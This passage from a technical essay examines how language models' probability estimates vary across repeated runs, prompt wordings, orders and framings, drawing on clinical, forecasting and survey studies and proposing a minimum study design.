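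Real experiments confirm that noise can be much larger than the effect of a prompt. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% of the variance, and repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model explained 34%. The rest came from differences between models and from prompts that affected some models more than others. These figures imply that with one run of each prompt on a single model, resampling noise would have caused about 69% of the variance in the number of ideas. For originality, it would have caused about 18%. Five of the ten prompts gave the models extra guidance, such as a creative persona, so the variance explained by prompts does not measure the effect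 of equivalent wordings. The results still show that the amount of noise depends on what the researcher measures.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance in models' correctness into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to changes in the prompt. The researchers ran each version only once, so the prompt part also contains any resampling noise, and they rightly describe it as an upper bound. In the example with wordings A and B, the same method would on average estimate the wording variance at 34.7 instead of 30.7. For a model unaffected by wording, the estimate would average 4 instead of 0.

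*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the two sources of variation in separate experiments. Each model answers one standard prompt with ten random seeds, then answers 30 variants of the prompt at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token. This takes fewer runs than repeating all 30 variants, but it assumes that answers to the standard prompt vary as much between runs as answers to the others. The answer at temperature zero can also differ from the average over runs. A model that would answer 20% in 55 runs out of 100 and 40% in the other 45 averages 29%, but answers 20% at temperature zero. A small change in wording could turn that answer into 40% while barely changing the average.

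The number of runs needed depends on how the researcher gets the probability. Three may be enough if the model states a percentage. If the estimate is the share of runs in which the model answers "yes" rather than "no", each run provides much less information, and distinguishing 22% from 35% takes about 90 runs of each note. Alkaeed and colleagues needed no repeats because they read the token probabilities directly, without letting the model write anything first.

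The US Food and Drug Administration distinguishes the two kinds of agreement in draft guidance, and *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from there. Repeatability is agreement between measurements made under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement across different conditions specified in advance. The estimates for wordings A and B have good repeatability within each wording but poor reproducibility between the two.

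Shyr and colleagues gave three older models 608 diagnostic cases with five instructions for how to reason, and ran each combination 100 times. To measure reproducibility, they turned the answers into embeddings, averaged them over the 100 runs to remove most of the resampling noise, and then compared the instructions. Their other reproducibility score is less useful for this purpose because it compares how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Two instructions could match perfectly on that score even if one leads to a diagnosis of meningitis and the other to migraine.

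### Cases, wordings, orders and runs together

The calculation for wordings A and B covers one patient and one source of disagreement besides noise. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests that human examiners score, extends it to several sources at once. In a crossed design, every case appears in every wording and every order, and the model reads each resulting text several times. The estimate for case c in wording w, order o and run r is then a sum:

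estimate = overall average + C + W + O + CW + CO + WO + CWO + noise.

C is the effect of the case, W of the wording and O of the order. The combined terms capture effects that depend on each other. CW, for example, is what happens when a clipped style raises the estimate for one patient and lowers it for another. Each term has its own variance component. Here is an invented set, in squared percentage points:

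| Source | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Case (C) | Patients differ in risk | 225 |
| Wording (W) | One style raises every estimate | 9 |
| Order (O) | One order raises every estimate | 1 |
| Case × wording (CW) | A style affects some patients differently | 22 |
| Case × order (CO) | An order affects some patients differently | 4 |
| Wording × order (WO) | An order matters more in one style | 0 |
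| Case × wording × order (CWO) | The effect depends on all three | 2 |
| Noise | Answers to the same text differ | 4 |

Every variance component except the case component is error. Together the error components add up to 42, which gives a single answer a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Style accounts for most of the error variance.

This table applies only if each wording is a style used for every patient, such as "clipped notes" or "full sentences". If someone writes six free paraphrases of each note, the third paraphrase of one patient's note has no particular connection to the third paraphrase of another's. The wording and case × wording components then merge into one, which has a variance of 31 here. The total error stays the same, but the study can no longer show whether a style shifts all estimates in one direction.

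Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, separates relative error, which changes the ranking of cases, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect all cases equally. If a hospital's notes are all in the same style, and that style adds 3 points to each estimate, the ranking doesn't change, but the shift can still push patients over a 30% threshold. If each patient's note has a different author, the style also distorts the ranking, because it adds 3 points to only some patients' estimates.

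In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34% of the variance in scores came from differences between the calls, 33% from some models scoring everything higher than others did, and 32% from models disagreeing about particular calls. When the seven models' scores were averaged, the rankings of the calls met a common standard of reliability for ten of the 13 measures, but the scores themselves met it for only five.

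Once researchers have the components, they can predict the error of a design before paying for it. If they average over n_w wordings, n_o orders and n_r runs of each text, the error variance for one case is

(W + CW)/n_w + (O + CO)/n_o + (WO + CWO)/(n_w n_o) + noise/(n_w n_o n_r),

where each letter now stands for its variance component. Runs appear only in the last term. In the invented example, asking the same text five times reduces the standard deviation of the error from 6.5 to 6.2 points, and asking it a thousand times would barely improve on that.

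Kishore works through a similar case with simulated scores for English learners' emails, so the numbers illustrate the method rather than the behavior of any real model. Five runs of one prompt on one model agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.93. When prompts and models also counted as sources of error, the reliability of a single score was 0.74, and five runs raised it only to 0.78. Kishore also made all the simulated models reward long answers. Because the models shared this bias, it counted as a real difference between cases, and no measure of agreement could detect it.

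Adding cases to an average does not reduce the error from a shift that affects all of them. Suppose a researcher uses one wording and one order to estimate the average risk of 1,000 patients from the invented table. The usual formula, which uses only the spread between patients, gives a standard error of 0.5 points. Including the shifts from the choice of wording and order raises the standard error to 3.2 points.

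*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) demonstrates this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. Messing simulated studies that replace the voters with one language model and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons per study, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because more data had narrowed them around a slightly wrong value. Some AI benchmarks base their intervals only on repeated runs of the same questions, and Messing recommends reading these intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

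### A minimum design

Messing advises researchers to start with a small crossed study of the factors that will vary in real use, find out which of them cause the most variance, and spend the remaining budget on those. For probability estimates, a reasonable minimum is 50 cases in six wordings and two orders, with three runs of each text, for a total of 1,800 answers.

The six wordings follow Kishore's recommendation of six to ten, which he makes for instructions but which applies equally well to case descriptions. With two wordings, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of a general wording effect runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate, so the estimate is almost uninformative. With six it runs from 0.6 to 2.5 times, and with ten from 0.7 to 1.8 times. Two orders likewise give an imprecise estimate of a general order effect. They can show whether order matters for particular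 patients, because 50 patients contribute to that component, but a study mainly about order should use six or more. Each fact is written as its own sentence so that every wording can be put into every order.

Two runs would be enough to estimate the noise, and a third protects against unusable answers. The cases should come from the setting where people will use the model, and many should be near the decision threshold, because patients at 2% or 95% will rarely flip even if the model's estimates vary considerably. Fifty cases give good estimates of the noise and of the case × wording component, but they are too few for a precise worst-case figure. If 20% of cases flip at least once, the margin of error is about 11 points, and halving it takes 200 cases.

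The report of such a study should include:

- every wording and order, and how the researchers checked that they were equivalent
- the model's exact version, the date, the temperature and any compression
- whether the estimates are stated numbers, token probabilities or shares of repeated answers
- the number of runs, and how many answers were refusals or unusable
- all variance components in points, with confidence intervals
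- the flip rate at a named threshold, with the number of versions
- the arbitrage metric or an analysis in log odds, if small probabilities matter

Compression is on the list because Alkaeed and colleagues found that storing Llama 3.1 8B's weights in four bits instead of 16 raised its flip rate on DiagnosisQA from 3% to 7%. Refusals need a separate count because a model that refuses nine times and answers once gives only one estimate. Its spread can't be measured, but a program could easily record it as perfect consistency.

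The choice of wordings matters most, because one bad version can dominate the result. Messing tested models on multiple-choice questions with five prompts, one of which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many of the answers to that prompt were cut off before the model had chosen an option. When he excluded that prompt, differences between the others explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off answers as wrong, differences between prompts would have explained 70%.

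## Asking the same question again

A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, and running it is arithmetic, so it isn't obvious that repeated estimates for the same note about the 71-year-old woman should show any resampling noise.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the variation is deliberate, since each token is normally sampled at random. Suppose the answer token has a 0.5 probability of being "20", 0.3 of being "25" and 0.2 of being "35". Answers from repeated runs will then have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, though nothing inside the model has changed.

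The random choices come from a generator that repeats its sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, anyone who fixes the seed, the text, the model and the computing conditions can reproduce a run. This helps with finding bugs, but it hides the noise without removing it, so the user would not see that another seed might have given 35%.

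Reasoning can amplify a small random difference between runs. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so a run that opens with the woman's low blood pressure may build a different argument from one that opens with her short illness. This may be why gpt-oss-120b predicted both death and survival for the same intensive care patient in *TRIAGE*.

Temperature zero removes the random choice, but the answers can still differ because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so it rounds up. If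 the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

The order of the additions can depend on other users' requests, because servers save time by processing many requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the same request can be processed in batches of different sizes, and how the chips split up their sums differently depending on the size. A hospital could therefore get a slightly different token probability for the woman at a busy time of day.

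Rounding differences rarely matter when one token is far more likely than the rest, but they can decide a near tie. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on. If the near tie is between "25" and "35", a rounding difference could move a temperature-zero estimate by ten percentage points.

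Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the combinations, or nearly three problems. The standard deviation was 1.71 points for a model of similar size that did not reason at length. The variation disappeared for both models with 32-bit arithmetic. Repeats on an unchanged setup tend to agree better. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four small open models without random sampling on 6,596 versions of school maths questions, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed.

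People who run open models themselves can avoid some of this. For example, vLLM, a program for serving models, has a mode that makes the output independent of the batch. Customers of a commercial service usually have no such control.

Even when a user repeats a question exactly, the model sometimes receives different text, because a chatbot website may add hidden instructions, remembered conversations or fresh search results. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares repeated answers through the website with those through the API, the connection that programs use. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, GPT-5.4 Thinking had a repeat agreement of 95.9% through the API and 77.5% through the website. On the science questions of the ARC test, repeat agreement was 99.1% through the API and 98.1% through the website. A hospital that tests a model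 through the API but gives its staff the website might therefore underestimate how much the answers vary.

### Five formulas for chest pain

In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) tested the September 2023 version of ChatGPT-4, now a very old model. They compared its answers with the TIMI score, which doctors use to judge the danger to patients with chest pain. The score gives one point for each of seven findings, such as being 65 or older. They generated a table of 10,000 simulated patients and uploaded it in five separate sessions, each time asking for a risk score for every patient and the weight of each finding.

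The model produced a new set of weights in every session. The table below scores two patients with these weights, rescaled to add up to seven like the TIMI points. Patient A has had repeated severe angina (heart-related chest pain) in the past day, and has electrocardiogram changes and a positive blood marker of heart damage. Patient B is over 65, has at least three risk factors for heart disease and has known coronary artery disease.

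| | TIMI | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe angina | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Electrocardiogram changes | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Positive marker | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| **Patient A, total** | **3.00** | **3.50** | **2.45** | **2.45** | **4.20** | **2.10** |
| **Patient B, total** | **3.00** | **3.15** | **4.20** | **4.20** | **3.15** | **4.20** |

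Patient A's score in session 4 is twice its score in session 5. Patient A comes out in more danger than patient B in sessions 1 and 4, and in less danger in the other three. All the weights are multiples of 0.35, which is 5% of seven, so the model seems to have picked round percentages here too.

ChatGPT's scores differed from the TIMI score in 45% of cases. This figure measures disagreement with TIMI, not disagreement between sessions. If the model had used session 5's weights every time, it would have been perfectly repeatable and would still have given patient A 2.10 instead of 3. Correlations between pairs of sessions ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, with an average of 0.91. Calculated from the weights, the standard deviation between sessions is about 0.4 points for a typical patient, compared with 0.9 for patient A, an unfavourable case.

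The study covers 10,000 patients but provides only five observations for measuring noise, because each session applied a single set of weights to every patient.

The sessions agreed much less when Heston and Lewis gave the model 44 facts from each patient's history and examination, without test results. In session 1, the model gave being married more weight than a previous heart attack (2.3% against 1.4%), but in session 4 it gave being married far less (0.6% against 4.2%). The model also named a likely diagnosis for each patient in each session. All five diagnoses fell in the same broad category, such as cardiovascular or pulmonary, for only 5% of patients, and at least three did for 56%.

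### Disaster victims and finance chiefs

In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024) used a design that better separates the sources of variation. They wrote nine prompts asking GPT-4 to sort casualties by the START protocol, which assigns red to people who need immediate care, yellow to those who can wait, green to the walking wounded and black to those expected to die. In September 2023, they ran each prompt ten times on each of 391 simulated patients, for a total of 35,190 answers.

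Differences between repeats of the same text accounted for 14% of the variation, between prompts for 4.2% and between patients for 81%. All ten repeats agreed for 49.3% of the combinations. For 9%, some repeats were at least two categories apart, so the same casualty might be red in one run and green in another.

Full agreement among ten runs is a demanding standard. A model that gave its usual answer 93% of the time would give it in all ten runs in only 48% of cases. The 4.2% reflects differences between the instructions in the prompts. It is not a wording effect in the sense used here, because the patient descriptions never changed. The choice of prompt still mattered despite its small share of the variation, since accuracy was 47% with the worst prompt and 72% with the best.

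Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) found much higher agreement in *CFOs Meet LLMs*. They asked GPT-5.4 to play the chief financial officer (CFO) of a particular company on a particular date and to rate the CFO's optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. The model produces this rating in the same way as a probability, although it isn't one. They made three identical calls for each of 6,075 real survey responses from 2002 to 2025. About 96% of the variance in the ratings was between survey responses, and only 4% was between identical calls for the same response.

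The standard deviation across the three calls averaged 2.2 points. The variance figures imply noise closer to 3.4 points, mostly because squaring gives more weight to the responses where the calls differed widely. So a minority of the CFOs probably got much less stable forecasts than the average suggests.

The share depends heavily on how much the cases differ, as with the emergency department and the ward, so 81% and 96% don't show that GPT-5.4 is that much steadier than GPT-4. The forecasts for different CFOs had a standard deviation of about 16 points, since the survey covers both booms and crises. If it had been 7 points, the same noise of 3.4 points would have made up 19% of the variance, about as much as repeats and prompts together in the disaster study.

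Where possible, the CFO prompts also included up to 12 of the person's past answers and the model's own earlier forecasts for that person, with an instruction to treat the past answers as a strong guide. This increases the differences between forecasts for different CFOs and probably reduces the variation across repeated calls for the same CFO. Forecasts for first-time respondents, who had no past answers, varied much less than their real answers. Within a quarter, the spread of these forecasts averaged 26% of the spread in the real answers, compared with 90% for people with a history. The spread among first-time respondents' forecasts was therefore about 4 points. If the noise in their forecasts was also 3.4 points, differences between CFOs would account for only 50% to 60% of the variance in single calls.

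Measured consistency also depends on the answer format. A score from 0 to 100 can shift by two points between runs, but a triage colour either stays the same or changes by a whole category. If GPT-4 gives yellow a probability of 55% and green 45%, two runs will produce different colours about half the time, even though the probabilities stay the same.

The correlation between repeated runs differs by model, though. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ten identical runs of three models, each predicting how the same 340 people had answered two survey questions. The intraclass correlations were 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini, and at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The people and questions were the same for every model, so they can't explain the gap. But GPT-5.4-mini may have predicted more similar answers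 for different people, which would lower its correlations and could account for part of the gap.

### Why middling estimates vary most

The noise also depends on the estimate itself. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models, all now old, for the probabilities of weather and political events in 2025, and repeated each prompt five times at temperature 1. The variance was largest for estimates near 50% and smallest near 0% and 100%. People's repeated judgments show the same pattern. The larger models' answers varied less.

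Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler, which psychologists developed for human judgment. A person imagines N examples, counts how many contain the event, and then moves the result towards 50% to allow for having so few examples. If the underlying probability is θ and β is the strength of that adjustment, the variance of the estimates is

Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)².

With ten examples and β = 1, the standard deviation of the estimates is 13 points when θ is 50% and 6 points when it is 5%. The average estimate for the 5% event is 12.5% because β pulls estimates towards 50%.

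The shape is weak evidence for this theory because many other mechanisms produce it. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that Costello and Watts's account of random miscounting fits the answers about as well. The scale also has an effect, because estimates that average 3% have almost no room to fall, and numbers between 0 and 1 with mean m cannot have a variance above m(1 − m).

Rounding errors also affect mid-range probabilities most. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran small open models 50 times, varying the other prompts in the batch, and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The underlying scores were about equally noisy across the whole range, but the formula that turns scores into probabilities flattens out near 0 and 1. With two possible tokens, a small change δ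 in the difference between their scores changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 points and one of 2% by 0.2 points.

In the chest-pain study, too, scores varied most for patients in the middle of the TIMI scale. Heston and Lewis suggest that ChatGPT performs worse for patients at intermediate risk, but some of the variation comes from the arithmetic of the scale. The weights always add up to seven, so a patient with none of the findings must score 0 and a patient with all of them must score 7. A patient with three of the seven findings can have any of 35 combinations, and each combination can get a different total.

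Whatever the cause, repeated estimates vary more around a decision threshold in the middle of the scale than around one near either end. Under the Bayesian Sampler formula, their standard deviation is 92% of its maximum at 30%, the hospital's threshold for closer observation, and 28% of its maximum at 2%.

### Repeat runs on newer forecasters

In October 2026, for *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash for the probability that each of 150 large cancer drug trials would run to completion. She repeated the question for six runs per trial. The median standard deviation was about 2 points (1.8 to 2.2), but some of DeepSeek's answers jumped between 0 and 100, even though Fezzi had requested temperature zero. Running such a case twice could show a user that the estimate was unstable.

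The models' repeated estimates may vary less for these trials than they would for future outcomes, because the models may have memorized some of the results. When given only a trial's design, with its title and registry number removed, the models could name the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of trials.

Forecasts that involve a web search seem to be much noisier. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives Brier scores for GPT-5.1 combined with the search service Perplexity. Single forecasts scored 0.1517, and averages of ten runs scored 0.1417. The size of the noise follows from that improvement. If a run's estimate is the model's long-run average plus a random error with variance σ², the error adds σ² to the expected Brier score. Averaging ten independent runs cuts this to σ²/10, so

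0.9σ² = 0.1517 − 0.1417 = 0.0100,

which makes σ about 0.105, or 10.5 points. This isn't directly comparable with Fezzi's median, since a few wild answers raise σ but barely affect a median. Some of the noise may also come from the search, if different runs found different pages. That would not count as resampling noise in the strict sense, but a user who asks twice gets both kinds.

A system that combines several forecasts can still give different answers to the same question. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested a forecaster, built on the small, older model Qwen2.5-7B, that searches for articles and takes the median of five forecasts. Two runs with different seeds differed by 6 percentage points on average, and 12% of the forecasts flipped.

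A stable overall score can hide variation in individual estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) ran models three times on 200 questions and scored the confidence they gave for their answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average Brier score of 0.103, with a standard deviation of 0.006 between runs. But independent errors of 10 percentage points in every estimate would move the average over 200 questions by only about 0.005, because most of them would cancel out. A researcher comparing models could therefore see a reliable score even if a person asking one question could get either 60% or 80%.

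The interpretation of the 13-point gap between the two notes about the 71-year-old woman depends on how much answers to the same note vary. If single answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and noise alone would almost never produce a 13-point gap. If the standard deviation of single answers is 10.5 points, two answers to the same note would differ by at least 13 points about 38% of the time.

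## Rewording the case

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues compared how much a model's probabilities differed between rewordings of a question and between repeats of the same text, using forecasts instead of patients. Their 104 questions were about future events, such as whether fighting between the United States and China will kill at least 100 people before 2050. GPT-4 wrote three rewordings of each question, and the researchers removed any they judged invalid. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now very old models, reasoned in writing about every version and gave a probability.

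For each question, the researchers recorded the largest gap between any two of the four versions:

| Model and temperature | Questions with a gap above 20 points | Average largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 0 | 30.8% | 21 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.5 | 22.1% | 16 points |
| GPT-4, 0 | 12.5% | 13 points |
| GPT-4, 0.5 | 14.4% | 13 points |

Each estimate was the median of three runs at temperature 0 or six runs at temperature 0.5, so a single outlier would rarely have caused a large gap. If estimates follow a bell curve, the largest gap among four versions averages about twice the standard deviation. The standard deviation between versions would then be about 6 points for GPT-4 and 8 to 10 points for GPT-3.5.

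To see how much of this was chance, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each question four times in identical words and analyzed the answers the same way. Only 6% of the questions had a gap above 20 points, compared with 30.8% when the wording varied. Chance therefore explains less than a fifth of GPT-3.5's large gaps. The researchers didn't run this control on GPT-4. If GPT-4 also had large gaps on 6% of questions without any rewording, chance would explain about half of its large gaps across wordings (12.5% of questions).

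Some of the gaps may come from changes in meaning. The original question about China is about deaths, but one rewording uses "casualties", which can include the wounded. A forecaster who reads the word that way should give a higher probability. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their manual check may have missed such cases.

Paleka and colleagues repeated the rewording test in December 2024 with newer models and the 0.01 pass mark for their arbitrage metric. o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed on more than half of the reworded pairs. This figure isn't comparable with GPT-4's 12.5%, because gaps much smaller than 20 points fail the newer test. The failure rate also includes resampling noise.

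### Which fact changes

Unlike a forecasting question, which is a single sentence, a case description has many sentences, and some matter much more than others. Fluri and colleagues tested a classifier on descriptions of 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The classifier was built on legal-BERT, a small language model trained on legal text. It reads a list of facts, gives each one a weight, and estimates the probability that a state violated someone's human rights. Its predictions were right about 82% of the time.

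In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo reworded a single fact chosen at random, and the researchers checked that the meaning stayed the same. The classifier's verdict changed only when its original estimate was close to 50%. In the other experiment, they reworded the fact the classifier weighted most heavily. This reversed the verdict in 50% of the cases where the classifier had found no violation and 7% of the cases where it had found one.

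The difference between 50% and 7% suggests that the rewordings did more than add random errors, which would push estimates both ways. Vocabulary may be one reason. The Court calls the person who brings a case the "applicant", but some rewordings in the paper's examples use "petitioner", and one calls a second-hand car a "used automobile". Such words might have unpredictable effects on a classifier trained on the Court's own prose. Another possibility is that the "no violation" estimates were closer to 50% before the rewording.

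Random rewording estimates how often an ordinary change of wording affects the model's answer. A hospital needs to know this if its nurses write in different styles but aren't trying to influence the answer. Targeted rewording tests how much a well-chosen change can affect the answer, which matters when the author of the description wants a particular result and can try several drafts. Suppose each draft of a legal case has an independent 2% chance of reversing the verdict. A test with one random rewording would suggest that the model is fairly stable, but a lawyer who tried 50 drafts would have a 64% chance of finding one that worked.

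Fluri and colleagues also searched for chess positions with large inconsistencies, using a program that kept the worst positions it found and altered them to find worse ones. The share of positions whose evaluation shifted by more than 0.75 after a change of orientation, on the scale from −1 to 1, was 0.01% among random positions and between 0.08% and 0.2% with the search. A figure from such a search is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter these failures, but it shows that random tests can miss most of the serious ones.

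### Medical questions

The clinical test by Alkaeed and colleagues in May 2026 has stricter checks on meaning than the forecasting test. It also has no resampling noise, so any change in an answer comes from the rewording. The 16 open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, had flip rates of 7% to 17% and worst-case instability of 15% to 37%. The probability of the preferred answer moved by 4 to 9 points on average.

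Worst-case instability, which counts the questions that switch between right and wrong in at least one version, can flatter a weak model. Here are four of the models on the harder of the two question sets, MedQA, where each question has five options:

| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Flip rate | Worst-case instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29% | 11% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 7% | 18% |
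| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B-Biomedical | 72% | about 15% | 37% |

The smallest model has the lowest worst-case instability of the 16 models, but it answers only slightly better than guessing. When its answer changes, it often moves from one wrong option to another, which this measure does not count. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical is the most accurate model on MedQA and also has the highest worst-case instability. A hospital that chose by accuracy alone would pick it, even though rewording can change whether its answer is right on more than a third of these questions.

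Reframing the question was usually the most disruptive type of rewording, followed by replacing clinical terms with everyday ones, especially on MedQA. Expanding or introducing abbreviations and switching from active to passive voice were the least disruptive. Everyday words are often less precise, which may explain part of this pattern. Rewriting "epigastric pain" as "stomach pain", for example, would lose the detail that the pain is in the upper middle of the abdomen. The clinician who reviewed the versions should have caught such a clear loss, but may have missed smaller ones.

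Medical training did not reliably make the models more stable. Alkaeed and colleagues compared medical models with general models of the same family and size. On the DiagnosisQA questions, the differences in flip rate ranged from 2.2 points in favour of the medical model to 2.7 points against it, and none was statistically significant. With about 100 questions in each set, a difference of 3 or 4 points could easily go undetected, so the result rules out a large benefit from medical training but not a modest one.

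A model's confidence was also a poor guide to how stable its answers were. Some models kept the same answer while their confidence changed a lot, and others switched answers with about the same confidence as before. Mistral 7B had an average confidence of 91% on the original MedQA questions but got 38% of them right.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) changed the tone of triage cases instead of their vocabulary. It also compared models on just the cases where the majority verdict of a group of clinicians stayed the same after the rewrite, to exclude rewrites that had altered the medical content. On one triage question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the cases had an uncertain tone. On another, a Qwen model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 67.1% when the language was colourful.

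The paper treats the remaining drops as a lower bound on how much models react to style alone. That seems too strong, because many clinicians can change their minds without changing the majority verdict. If nine out of ten clinicians want to see a patient after reading the plain version and six out of ten do after reading the hesitant one, the majority verdict is the same, but the clinicians have also treated the tone as evidence.

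### The same odds, stated as a gain or a loss

In the lung cancer experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, more people chose radiation when they read how many patients died instead of how many survived. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, ran a similar test on seven language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 240 scenarios in which someone has to decide about a treatment, an investment, a career or education choice, or a legal or consumer claim. One version might give a 60% chance that the treatment works, and the other a 40% chance that it doesn't. The models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

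The advice changed in 32.4% of the comparisons. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, changed its advice in 63% of them, GPT-5 in 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23%. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. All other changes were into or out of "uncertain".

At least 92% of the 2,153 changes were towards caution when the text mentioned failure. In 1,301 of them, the answer went from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Averaging repeated answers would not remove a bias like this, because the errors don't cancel out.

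Resampling noise can't explain the result either. Zhang and colleagues ran three of the models three times on each version of a smaller set of scenarios with more conversational wording. Answers disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons between runs of the same text and in 34.3% of comparisons between the gain and loss versions.

The models also rated the risk of the proposed action from 1 to 5. Ratings were higher in the loss version, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 points when it was 80%. Three people who didn't know which version each answer came from also judged that the answers to the loss version presented more risk. So the framing changed the explanations a user would read as well as the one-word verdicts.

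This experiment measures advice rather than probability estimates, because the prompt gave the probability. A model could therefore estimate the woman's risk at 22% under every wording of her note and still recommend different care depending on whether the doctor asked about a 22% chance of needing intensive care or a 78% chance of avoiding it. The scenario and the decision were otherwise the same, and a worried user doesn't have worse odds. Different advice is therefore hard to defend on the grounds that people who mention failure are often worried about it and an adviser should notice.

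### Facts and hearsay

Rewording can also change who vouches for a fact. "She has had a fever for two days" states the fever as fact, while "she reports a fever for two days" attributes the claim to the patient. Both forms are common in medical notes, and many writers would treat them as interchangeable.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how much models distinguish between information presented as fact and information presented as hearsay. Each item described a situation and asked for the probability of a statement about it, with or without a new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, a wet street suggests rain, but less so if a street-cleaning lorry has just passed. In half of the tests, the new sentence followed the words "Here is something else you learned", and in the other half it followed "Someone said that". The model gave its estimates with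 and without the new sentence in separate calls.

In all 15 setups, the models on average moved in the right direction when the sentence stated a fact, by 16 to 29 points. The reported version reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of them. These are the results for some of the newer models:

| Model | Average movement, stated fact | Reduction when reported | Wrong direction, stated | Wrong direction, reported |
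|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 points | 5.4 points | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 points | 3.1 points | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 points | 4.1 points | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.0% | 7.9% |

An anonymous report is weaker evidence than an established fact, so a smaller movement is not a failure of invariance. Nobody knows how much smaller it should be, and Jhang doesn't claim to. Movements in the wrong direction are harder to defend. If a passing lorry makes rain a less likely explanation, hearing about the lorry from a stranger should not make rain more likely. Jhang concludes that presenting a fact as a report changes the direction in which estimates move, but noise could produce some of the same pattern. If a report brings the average movement closer to zero, random variation will more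 often reverse the direction of individual movements.

Tests of rewording should check that the reworded descriptions are actually equivalent. When a program changes "has a fever" to "reports a fever", current models' estimates shift by a few points, which may be justified because a patient can report a fever without having one.

### Why overall scores hide the changes

A model's overall results can look almost unaffected by rewording, as Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) found in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*. They tested eight older open models from the Falcon and Mistral families on thousands of simple statements, half true and half false. They generated ten rewordings of each statement and kept about eight, after checking that the original and the rewording each entailed the other. They estimated the models' confidence in each version with several methods. The most accurate was a probe,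 a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

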